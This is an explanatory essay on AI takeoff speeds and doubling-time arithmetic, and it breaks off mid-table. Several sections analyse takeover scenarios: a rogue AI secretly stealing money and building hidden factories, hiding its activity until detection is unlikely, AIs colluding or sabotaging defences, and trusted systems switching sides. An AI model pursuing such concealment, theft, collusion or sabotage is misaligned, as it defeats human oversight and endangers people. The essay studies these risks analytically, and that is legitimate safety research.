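# Foom, one-week doubling times and the human capacity to respond

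## What foom, fast takeoff and a one-week doubling time mean

"Foom" is an informal word for a very fast takeoff of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI that improves AI. Takeoff can mean either the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or the period in which AI transforms the economy. People who worry about foom fear that events will move faster than anyone can respond, but they do not all have the same events in mind.

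A 2024 exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site for reasoning and AI risk, shows the difference. In the comments under Erdil's (2024) post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one commenter had estimated that robots and the industry needed to make them might double every one or two years, and concluded that foom was no cause for worry unless someone could justify a shorter doubling time. The reply was apparently by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (the commenter addresses a "Daniel" and elsewhere mentions an estimate reached with Kokotajlo). According to the reply, foom happens inside a laboratory with a fixed amount of computing hardware. The superintelligent systems in that laboratory then direct the building of chip plants, factories and biology labs, and this second stage might take several years.

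The commenter replied that they had understood foom to mean "science fiction takeoff speeds, such as doubling times of a week". They added that such speeds would be a problem if people could not also double their own resources every week, and described a race between a rogue AI's factories and humanity's.

The two hardly disagreed about factories. Kokotajlo expected the second stage to start at about twice the speed of China's growth and then accelerate, and the commenter called that fair. They were using "foom" for different processes. Someone who takes it to mean that factories double every week can dismiss it by pointing out how long factories take to build, but that objection doesn't address the laboratory version.

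Erdil's post concerns a similar confusion about speed. AI doesn't think millions of times faster than people do just because the clock of a graphics processor, the usual chip for AI, ticks about a billion times a second while synapses in the brain fire 1 to 100 times a second. To produce each word fragment, a typical language model of early 2024 had to do about 200 matrix multiplications one after another, and an efficient multiplication takes at least 100 microseconds or so. That comes to 20 milliseconds a fragment, or 50 fragments a second, not far from human reading speed. Many copies can run side by side, which increases the total work done but doesn't shorten any single chain of thought. The clock doesn't set the pace of the whole process, just as the pace of research in a laboratory doesn't set the pace of construction outside it.

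### Doubling times, and four things that may double

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. A quantity that starts at Q₀ and has a doubling time T reaches Q₀ × 2^(t/T) after a time t. For an annual growth rate g, the doubling time in years is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). At 15% a year, the figure the LessWrong commenter used for China's industrial expansion, the doubling time is five years. At 30% it is 2.6 years.

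A quantity that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks and a millionfold in twenty. After a year, or 52 doublings, it is about 4.5 quadrillion times its starting size. At that rate, a million robots of 100 kilograms each would grow in a year to a population with about six times the mass of the Moon. Anything made of matter can therefore double weekly only for a short time.

In arguments about takeoff, four different quantities may be doing the doubling.

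- Software ability is how much useful AI work a given set of chips can deliver. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from a careers charity, the number of AI models that a fixed number of chips can run has grown more than threefold a year over the past five years. That is a doubling time of under eight months.
- The stock of AI chips depends on factories. 80,000 Hours puts the doubling time of chip production at roughly a year, and a stock fed at that rate comes to double about once a year too.
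- Physical capital includes robots, buildings, machine tools, mines and power plants. The commenter made a useful point about what doubling means here. Robots might assemble another robot in a few hours, but to double the robot population for good, somebody has to double the mines, the steel forges, the chip plants and the electricity supply as well.
- World output is the value of all goods and services that people produce in a year. It doubles about every 25 years, by the figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

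Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100,000 digital researchers, and its software doubles in efficiency every week for ten weeks. The laboratory installs no new chips in that time, and the rest of the world carries on as usual.

| Quantity | Doubling time assumed | Growth in ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Software ability in the laboratory | 1 week | about 1,000-fold |
| World stock of AI chips | 1 year | 14% |
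| Physical capital | 5 years | 2.7% |
| World output | 25 years | 0.5% |

The laboratory now runs the equivalent of 100 million researchers. Its effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) has risen a thousandfold on the same machines. World output has risen by half of one percent, which a statistician could not distinguish from growth in an ordinary quarter. The example shows that software efficiency could double every week while the economy still looked normal, but it does not show that such doubling is likely.

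An industrial explosion without a software explosion is also conceivable. 80,000 Hours mentions fruit flies, which can copy a brain and a small body in about a week, as a hint that physical replication might eventually become very fast. If machines multiplied at that rate while their software stayed the same, everybody would see it.

### How the definitions developed

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early description of the basic idea in 1965. He imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His definition concerns ability alone, and does not give a timescale or mention the economy. The speed of the process depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before, which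 Good did not estimate.

Speed became the main subject in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the matter on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected gradual change over decades or centuries, with many people inventing technologies that build on one another, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from human-like to unimaginably more capable in anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. They also disagreed about whether a single project could get ahead of the rest of the world. Even so, Hanson has projected doubling times of weeks for an economy run by machines.

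The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his scheme. The clock starts when a machine reaches human level and stops when it is radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also wrote down an equation:

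rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence I, so that optimization power is c × I, and recalcitrance stays at a constant R. Intelligence then grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69 × R/c. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last.

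The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show which case is the real one. Much depends on crossover, Bostrom's term for the point after which most of a system's improvement comes from its own work. An ordinary tool can be far from that point. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The guide disputes Bostrom's argument for a fairly fast takeoff, and calls the assumption that growth is explosive before crossover, or that crossover is near, its most controversial step.

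Bostrom's durations are for a whole takeoff, not a single doubling. A takeoff lasts as long as the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. If superintelligence were ten doublings above human level (an illustrative number), a one-week doubling time would give a ten-week takeoff, which is moderate by Bostrom's standard. To finish in three days, the system would have to double about every seven hours. Nobody knows how many doublings it would take, or even which scale to count them on. The research group AI Impacts, which lists Bostrom's categories alongside later ones, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

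In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration, and proposed a test that an outsider could check, based on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. Christiano expected a slow takeoff mainly because people usually build a slightly worse version of a thing first, and a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy.

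A takeoff can count as slow on Christiano's test however fast growth eventually becomes. World output could double in four years, then in one, then every week. Such a takeoff might also feel fast along the way. The LessWrong page *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and AI output triples every year. Suppose human output stays at 100. AI output climbs over four years from about 1 to 100, and total output goes from 101 to 104, 111, 133 and 200. In the fifth year AI output reaches 300 and the total doubles to 400. Total output falls just short of doubling in the first four years, but ordinary growth in human output would be enough to complete the doubling. This therefore counts as a slow takeoff, although annual growth jumps from 7% to 100% in three years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would count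 as fast. In this example, the classification depends on whether AI output doubles in six months or in nearly eight, and both are much longer than a week.

In the LessWrong thread, Kokotajlo defined an intelligence explosion as the period in which AI research and development progresses at least ten times faster than it did at the time of writing. The commenter had objected that a process with several stages cannot run faster than its slowest one, and had named algorithms, computing power, data and robotics as the ingredients. Kokotajlo accepted the principle, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). However large s becomes, the gain cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p). For a tenfold speed-up, the steps AI cannot shorten, such as waiting for an experiment to finish on a fixed set of chips, must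 therefore take up no more than a tenth of current research time. Kokotajlo's best guess was that the overall gain would still exceed ten, but the commenter wanted numbers.

Even this threshold is slower than a weekly doubling. 80,000 Hours reports that software efficiency grows threefold a year. If "progress" means software efficiency and that is the starting pace, progress ten times faster would mean a doubling roughly every three weeks. A one-week doubling would require progress more than thirty times faster.

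### Yudkowsky's objection to measuring output

In an online chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky responded to *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He had little objection to its test as a formal matter. If an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as a doubling of world output within a year, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first. But he thought the wording misdescribed what he feared. In his main scenario "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", so a year of extreme growth would never appear in the statistics.

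He gave several reasons why dangerous ability might not show up in output. One is that regulation and institutional delay limit what AI can contribute. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so designing one in an hour would change little. Another is that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to avoid anything suspicious until it is certain of hiding everything, and it might get from one point to the other very quickly. He also argued that a forerunner with most of the technology need not have a sizable share of the effect. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nothing like 10% of humanity's impact on the world.

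Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will build AI to be useful. They will make easy improvements long before these can accumulate into a sudden leap. He also expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

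Yudkowsky's objection is sound as a point about measurement. Output depends on what people have deployed, and deployment comes after ability. Output statistics can also barely change after an enormous gain in whatever AI does well. Suppose economists value output with a fixed basket of goods, and AI makes half the basket ten times cheaper. The same spending then buys 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the figure rises only to 2.0, because the other half is now almost the whole cost.

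As a forecast, the objection requires much more, because an AI would have to gain decisive physical power without first earning, building or trading enough to show up in growth figures. Yudkowsky supports this with scenarios and analogies, which show that it is conceivable. Ordinary growth figures are therefore no evidence either way about what is happening inside a laboratory, and finding out requires looking at the research itself.

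Opinion has also shifted since 2008. Early discussions focused on whether an intelligence explosion could happen literally overnight. 80,000 Hours says few people now find that plausible, since experiments and training runs take time. Its article cites no survey, but the scenarios it describes are consistent with that claim. People who expect a faster takeoff predict an intelligence explosion lasting three to twelve months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. Those who expect a slower takeoff think both will build up over five to twenty years. In one illustration, three years of software progress happen in one year, and 10 million digital workers become 270 million on the same chips, doubling about every eleven weeks.

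Agreeing on terms would not end the dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, concludes that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive. It also concludes that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different views. Agreed terms would at least keep people from mistaking evidence about factories for evidence about software. The commenter's original reading of foom requires a one-week doubling time. Bostrom's fast takeoff implies a doubling time at least that short if superintelligence lies several doublings above human level. None of the other definitions requires doubling that fast.

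| Definition | Quantity | Threshold | One-week doubling required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion (1965) | Machine ability | A machine designs machines better than itself | No, it sets no speed |
| Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate | Time from human-like AI to superintelligence | A few hours to a few years | No |
| Bostrom's fast takeoff (2014) | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Minutes to days | Not stated, but several doublings in that time would each take less than a week |
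| Bostrom's moderate takeoff (2014) | The same | Months or years | No, though ten weekly doublings would fit |
| Christiano's slow takeoff (2018) | World output | A complete four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | No |
| Fast takeoff by Christiano's test | World output | A one-year doubling with no complete four-year doubling before it | No |
| Kokotajlo's intelligence explosion (2024) | Pace of AI research | At least ten times the pace of early 2024 | No, roughly three weeks if pace means software efficiency |
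| The LessWrong commenter's first reading of foom (2024) | Resources such as factories and robots | Doubling every week | Yes |

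## The arithmetic of a race between two growth rates

In the comments under Erdil's post, the commenter who doubted foom supported that doubt with an example. A superintelligent AI steals $1 billion and starts building factories in secret, and its resources double every two years. People raise $100 billion and invest it openly in robot factories, which double every four years because people run them less efficiently. Ten years later the AI has $32 billion and people have $400 billion. Somebody notices the AI's unregistered factories, by infrared imaging or by luck, and the fighting starts with people far ahead.

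The $400 billion counts only the two doublings that people complete in the first eight years. Over the full ten years they complete two and a half, which comes to about $566 billion. That makes their lead nearly 18 to 1, which is larger than the commenter thought, but it started at 100 to 1 and keeps shrinking.

### When the smaller side catches up

Call the AI's starting resources A₀ and its doubling time dA. People start with R times as much, and their resources double in a time dH. After a time t, the two sides have:

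AI: A₀ × 2^(t/dA)

People: R × A₀ × 2^(t/dH)

The AI draws level when these are equal, which means that 2^(t/dA − t/dH) = R. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides and solving for t gives the overtaking time:

T = log2(R) / (1/dA − 1/dH)

The numerator is people's starting lead, measured in doublings. The denominator is how many more doublings the AI completes per year than people do. If the AI's doubling time is no shorter than theirs, it never catches up.

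A hundredfold lead is about 6.64 doublings. In the commenter's example, the AI completes half a doubling a year and people complete a quarter, so the gap closes by a quarter of a doubling a year and disappears after about 27 years, when each side has $10 trillion. The commenter also wondered whether people might double every three years, or only every five. The AI would then catch up after about 40 years or 22 years, respectively.

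If the AI's resources double every week and nothing else changes, they match people's resources in 6.7 weeks. People's resources grow by about 2% in that time.

| AI's doubling time | People start 100 times ahead | 10,000 times ahead | 1 million times ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 27 years | 53 years | 80 years |
| 1 year | 8.9 years | 18 years | 27 years |
| 6 months | 3.8 years | 7.6 years | 11 years |
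| 1 month | 6.8 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 1 week | 6.7 weeks | 13 weeks | 20 weeks |

(People's resources double every four years throughout.)

When the doubling time is one week, a larger lead delays being overtaken very little. Each doubling of the lead adds only about a week, compared with four years in the commenter's race. Someone who starts a million times ahead, roughly the ratio of a large national budget to one household's savings, loses the lead in 20 weeks.

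Ordinary increases in people's growth rate hardly help either. If people doubled their resources every year instead of every four years, the AI would need about 16 hours longer to overtake them. To stay ahead for a full year, they would have to double every eight days. So the commenter was almost exactly right that weekly doubling would be a problem unless people could also double weekly. In the slower race, people would never lose their lead if they doubled every two years instead of every four.

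*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, does a similar calculation for a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. The company has $1 trillion of physical capital, the rest of the world has about $400 trillion, and the monopoly will last nine more months. The company would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else in time, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. The essay considers such a pace unlikely immediately after human-level AI arrives and estimates a doubling time of about a year, though a later note calls faster doubling more plausible after a software intelligence explosion. If the company's capital doubled every year and the rest of the world's doubled every 30 years, the company would need about nine years to overtake everyone else.

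These sums treat a dollar as equally useful to both sides, but the commenter thought the AI would need to use its resources much more effectively. If the AI gets m times as much out of each dollar, R becomes R/m in the formula. An AI ten times as effective would catch up in 13 years instead of 27. After ten years, when the commenter's war begins, it would need to be about 18 times as effective to fight on equal terms.

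Weekly doubling cannot last long, because a year of it would multiply the starting quantity by about 4.5 quadrillion. Even using energy from beyond the Earth would not extend it by much. Forethought notes that only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, but growing by a factor of a billion takes just 30 doublings, or 30 weeks.

That is limited comfort, because a process needs only seven doublings to overcome a 100-fold lead. In the example, one that doubled weekly for two months and then stopped would have overtaken people. One that stopped after five weeks would have grown 32-fold and still be behind. How many times the process can double before it runs out of materials, energy or sites therefore matters as much as how fast it doubles.

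### What a delay costs

The formula assumes that people are growing their resources from the first day, but somebody has to notice the danger and decide to act. If that takes time L, the AI grows by a factor of 2^(L/dA) before anyone responds.

| AI's doubling time | Growth in 4 weeks | In 12 weeks | In 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 16-fold | 4,096-fold | 67 million-fold |
| 1 month | 1.9-fold | 6.8-fold | 63-fold |
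| 1 year | 5% | 17% | 41% |
| 2 years | 3% | 8% | 19% |

Suppose a government takes twelve weeks to act. With a two-year doubling time, the AI goes from $1 billion to $1.08 billion in that time, so the delay makes almost no difference. With a one-week doubling time, it reaches $4.1 trillion, about 40 times as much as people have. It overtakes them in the seventh week, before the government has acted.

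Speeding up after a delay gains little time. Suppose people start with 100 times the resources of an AI that doubles weekly, and they take four weeks to react. By then they have about 6 times its resources. If they then somehow begin doubling their own resources every month, the AI catches up 7.5 weeks from the start instead of 6.7, a gain of five and a half days.

People also can't react to a secret project until it is large enough to detect. Suppose nobody can detect the AI's factories until they are worth $10 billion. Growing to that size from $1 billion takes 3.3 doublings. In the commenter's race, people find the factories after about six and a half years and have 20 years left before the AI catches up. If the factories double every week, people find them after 3.3 weeks and have 3.3 weeks left.

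People responding to the AI wouldn't need as many factories as it has. They could cut the power, seize the sites or bomb them, and a small force might manage that if it arrived early. The arithmetic gives the size of the target by the time anyone acts, but not how much force would be enough to stop it.

### If growth itself accelerates

Both doubling times in the formula are constant. Forethought points out that this matters a great deal for who comes out ahead. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. Once machines can supply all the labour, however, more output can buy more labour, which produces more output, and growth may speed up as an economy gets bigger. Forethought represents this with the equation

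Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Take two economies with the same k, one twice the size of the other. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 1.8-fold, and a lead of 2 to 1 has become 11 to 1.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the same distinction about rival AIs. He also described a worse case, in which whoever first makes a sudden leap, such as a hundredfold gain in computing power, can use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

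If both sides have the same technology, this kind of acceleration favours the larger side, which in the commenter's example is people. A rogue AI with a hundredth of their resources would need a k more than 100 times theirs to overtake them. But people benefit from their size only if they pool their resources. A hundred companies with $100 billion between them would lose that benefit if each kept its factories to itself. Forethought likewise argues that the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another.

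### The argument that people would use the same AI

The commenter also argued that people would have the same technology as the rogue AI and would direct its use themselves. They could run models that keep no memory from one task to the next, or weaker and more specialised ones. In a war, they could give these models one battle at a time to solve, after removing any detail that would reveal whether it was real. Every advance that made the rogue AI grow faster would then be available to people too, so dH would move towards dA and the overtaking time would grow towards infinity.

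Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, call a general version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI has for gaining influence, people with AI on their side could pursue an equally good one. If they begin with 99% of the resources, they should then expect to end up with about 99%. They might still lose if they copy the opponent's moves one step behind, because the assumption is only that a good strategy exists for them.

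In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same. Buterin (2025) raised a related objection to this in *My response to AI 2027*. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can at least fit buildings with sensors and air filters against engineered diseases. He added that his arguments become stronger the longer advanced AI takes to arrive.

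For this to work, people must have copies they can trust, find out about the rogue AI in time, and be able to use the technology to build their own factories. Access to factories looks the easiest to secure at slow speeds. Forethought expects technology to spread by default, because AI companies will want to sell their services to places that already have workers, machines and raw materials. Copying is also easier than inventing. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods from American companies, and Forethought observes that OpenAI made systems similar to its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it. A leading country would need a large, coordinated effort to stop the spread, while a single company would find it easier to keep its technology to itself.

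Copying the AI's methods takes time, even when it is free. If people adopt those methods after a lag and then grow just as fast as the AI, the ratio between the two sides stays fixed from that point on. With a two-year doubling time, a three-year lag leaves people permanently 59 times ahead. With a one-week doubling time, a three-week lag leaves them 13 times ahead, and a seven-week lag leaves them permanently behind.

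This explains much of a disagreement about how long a lead is too long. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, wrote that defenders whose AI was six months behind would probably lose. The researcher Tom Davidson replied there that six months seemed fine, since an AI takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to roll out. Both can be right about the quantity they have in mind. With a two-year doubling time, the number of factories grows 19% in six months. If software efficiency improves at ten times its recent pace of threefold a year, it increases by a factor of 243 in the same period. Kokotajlo also worried less about the number of factories than about cleverness, since the more advanced AI might think of a plan the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures.

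### Whether the copies are on the right side

Trust is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because an untrustworthy copy strengthens the other side. In one ending of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo explains, nobody ever works out how to make AI loyal to anyone, though the leading company wrongly believes it has. Others may find a solution later, but by then the company's systems can obstruct them.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made a more general point in the comments under Kokotajlo's post. If the best AIs have all formed a coalition, its members would have to supply the defensive technology Buterin counts on, and they could fail to deliver it or deliver something that doesn't work. Hundreds of AI companies might not solve this, because they would train their models with similar methods on similar data. Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences (ones with goals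 people did not intend) would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. A third commenter suggested that one of them might prefer a deal with people, who could offer it a larger share than its rivals would. Someone replied that people would have no way to enforce such a deal.

Davidson proposed that a company could catch sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts come up with an excellent idea that the AI left out, the omission is some evidence of bad intent, and the company can train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo was doubtful. He said the public cannot force AI companies to adopt its preferred reforms today, since a firm can always do something vaguely similar and people never agree enough that it is acting in bad faith. Finnveden answered that a company united in its suspicion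 would have far more leverage over its own AI than a few campaigners have over a company. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted their AI and worried about competitors and China.

So the dispute is largely about what the people in charge believe. A suspicious operator would take the commenter's precautions, such as using models without memory, but a confident one might skip them. An AI without memory, or a deliberately weaker one, also probably does less useful work, which lengthens people's doubling time in the formula. People can accept that when growth is slow. If they double every three years and the rogue AI every two, a 100-fold lead still lasts 40 years.

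### Taking resources, or being given them

An AI doesn't have to build everything it uses. Steven Byrnes, quoted by the Alignment Forum reader Max Ra, lists advantages that an out-of-control AI would have over a well-behaved one: it could steal, lie and start wars, and it would not have to settle disagreements among human groups.

Theft can drastically shorten the commenter's race. If the AI steals $10 billion of the $100 billion that people hold, their lead falls from 100 times the AI's wealth to about 8 times, and the AI overtakes them in 12 years instead of 27. If it steals $49.5 billion, the two sides are level on the first day. Disunity also shortens the race. If the $100 billion is split equally among ten rival groups, the AI overtakes each of them after 13 years.

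*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an analysis of whether defensive AI could hold off a hostile one, argues that the defender has a basic disadvantage because it has to obey the law. A hostile AI can spread to any server it can hack, and pay people with money from stolen accounts. A defensive AI answers to owners who are liable for what it does. If it works for a private security firm, it may have few legal options outside its clients' own systems. If it works for the police, it has to wait until somebody breaks a law, and then stay within the country's borders. If it works for an army, it can act abroad, but it risks starting a war.

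But according to the analysis, the defenders may also have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, all of which a fugitive lacks. The simple sum also leaves out the practical limits on theft. Stolen money still has to be turned into a factory, and a stolen factory still needs electricity, parts and people or robots to run it. The owners are likely to notice the theft, so an AI that depends on secrecy can't steal half of everything and stay hidden. Theft is therefore a strong objection for computing power and money, which can change hands quickly, and a weaker one where the AI needs mines and steelworks.

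An AI system that people trust can avoid most of these limits, because nobody raises an alarm about a system that is doing its job. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a future in which people have handed over so much to AI systems that they can no longer reverse the decision, because AIs do almost all the work and don't want it reversed. In the commenter's example, suppose that AI systems secretly sympathetic to the rogue run 60% of the human factories. People appear to lead by 100 to 1, but if those systems change sides, people have $40 billion and the rogue has $61 billion. Ordinary detection doesn't help, since the factories have permits and everyone knows where they are.

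The commenter reasonably asked why people would trust a superintelligent system's advice at all, and people might refuse to. But *AI 2027* assumes that the AI has convinced its makers and the government, and Kokotajlo says that once a deceptive AI has reached that position, the outlook for humanity is grim. The resource argument doesn't rebut this claim, because it depends on people controlling what they own.

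### Winning with a small share

The overtaking time also assumes that an AI must at least match people before it can defeat them. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether a decisive ability would show up beforehand in economic growth. Yudkowsky compared the problem to the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it became self-sustaining, the pile was already almost critical but produced little useful power. An AI's ability to do harm might likewise jump at some threshold without a large increase in what it owned.

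The offence-defence analysis states the worry as a "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one area, and winning there is enough to take over, then success in all the other areas doesn't save the defender. This is close to a definition, so it can't show that such an area exists. But it does imply that defenders must block every route to a takeover, which gets harder as the number of routes grows. If there are five routes and defenders have an independent 95% chance of blocking each, they block all five only 77% of the time. Adding layers of defence to the same route, by contrast, reduces the risk quickly. Three independent layers that each let through one attack in five would together let through fewer than one in a hundred. The real figure would be higher, because a clever attacker would look for a weakness that all three layers share.

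Buterin doubts that any of the usual routes, including engineered diseases and hacking, would reliably wipe out humanity. Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare against any particular attack, and he expects real events to be messier than the clean bioweapon strike in his scenario. But he thinks there may be no such rival by then. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had a trustworthy AI, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, doubted that defences would come first in any case. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. One missing product is only weak evidence against the assumption that a defence appears as soon as it is technically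 possible.

At a two-year doubling time, the commenter was right about the case in the example. A rogue AI that starts with a hundredth of people's resources and has to grow its own stays behind for decades, and is likely to be found long before it catches up. The danger at such speeds comes from an AI that already runs the factories or can do decisive harm while still small, and the commenter's argument fails in those cases. At a one-week doubling time, the argument fails even without theft, misplaced trust or a secret weapon, unless people adopt the same methods within a few weeks. If they don't, they can expect to keep their lead no longer than the overtaking time, unless they interrupt the AI's growth or it runs out of materials first.

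## Models and measurements of AI research speeding itself up

Those calculations assume a one-week doubling time. Software is the most likely thing to double that fast, because a better algorithm can run on chips a laboratory already owns. Whether it would do so depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one, and a simple model describes that feedback.

Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research and the stock of chips never changes. Call the efficiency of the software S. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to S. What the effort achieves depends on the returns to research, r, which is how many times S doubles when cumulative research input (all the research anyone has done so far) doubles. Together these assumptions give

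dS/dt = k × S^(1+p), with p = 1 − 1/r

where k sets the starting speed. The value of p follows from the definition of r. If C is cumulative research, S is proportional to C^r, and C grows at a rate proportional to S. So dS/dt is proportional to C^(r−1) × S. Because C is proportional to S^(1/r), that comes to S^(2−1/r), which is S^(1+p).

Each doubling of S takes 2^(−p) times as long as the one before. At r = 1, each doubling needs twice as much new research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers do it, so the doubling time stays constant. At r = 2, cumulative research has to rise only 41% to double S, and each doubling takes less time than the last. At r = 0.8, it has to rise 138%, and each doubling takes longer even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

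Now suppose software takes three months to double at the moment AI takes over the research.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until software doubles weekly | Time until then | Total improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | never | – | – |
| 1 | the same | never | – | – |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 41 | 3.8 years | 1.8 trillion-fold |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 22 | 110 weeks | 4.8 million-fold |
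| 2 | 29% shorter | 7 | 41 weeks | 169-fold |

Forethought has estimated that software can improve by about 12 orders of magnitude (a trillionfold, or 40 doublings) before it reaches its limit. The cases with r = 1.2 and r = 2 reach weekly doubling well within that limit. At r = 1.1, software reaches the limit just before it doubles weekly, so on these assumptions weekly doubling requires an r somewhat above 1.1, not just above 1. The time needed also depends on the starting pace. At the recent rate of threefold a year, software doubles in 7.6 months, and from there even r = 2 would take about two years to produce weekly doubling.

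Researchers also duplicate one another's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) includes this in a fuller version of the model, in which doubling the number of researchers working at once multiplies their output by 2^λ, with λ no greater than 1. The dividing line stays at r = 1, but p shrinks to λ × (1 − 1/r). If λ is one half, the r = 2 case takes 75 weeks instead of 41, and the r = 1.2 case would need a 23 trillion-fold improvement, more than Forethought's estimate allows.

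### How long one turn of the loop takes

The formula soon gives absurd results if taken literally. At r = 2, software that had improved a trillionfold would be doubling every eight seconds, and no laboratory could train or test anything in that time. The equation wrongly treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next.

Ord replaces this with a loop that takes time to complete. He calls the duration of one turn the generation time, and distinguishes it from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each turn improves the system. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain from each turn. If each turn also multiplies capability by the same factor, growth accelerates while the turns get shorter, then settles into a steady exponential. Ord finds it quite plausible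 that growth would follow this path and then plateau as the room for improvement runs out.

Steady exponential growth could still have a doubling time of one week. The efficiency gain this would require from each new model depends on how long a laboratory takes to train and test it. If that takes three months, each model would have to be 8,192 times as efficient as its predecessor. The gain would have to be about twentyfold if it takes a month, twofold if it takes a week, and only 10% if it takes a day.

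Ord's examples of real loops take from seconds to decades. Redesigning a scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and instructions, can take seconds. Designing a better method for pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Ord expects the very short loops to stop producing gains quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Weekly doubling would therefore require either drastically shorter training or a long supply of improvements that a laboratory can make without retraining. AI could shorten training by making it more efficient, but Ord expects those gains to reach a limit too.

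Progress could still be fast by ordinary standards. If AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, a year would bring a decade's worth of progress, which Ord considers dangerous in itself.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can yet observe a laboratory in which AI does all the research, so estimates of r come from historical data. Over a period of steady progress, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses figures in which both triple every year, which gives an r of 1.

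*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its own estimate with earlier ones. Erdil and two co-authors based theirs on the history of computer chess, Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought used computer vision, and a team at the research group Epoch AI used both computer vision and language models. Tadepalli's estimate pools four measures of efficiency. The main one is how fast the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a science test has fallen. The last column of the table shows the simple model's result for each central estimate, again from a three-month start.

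| Data | Central estimate of r | Range | Time until software doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
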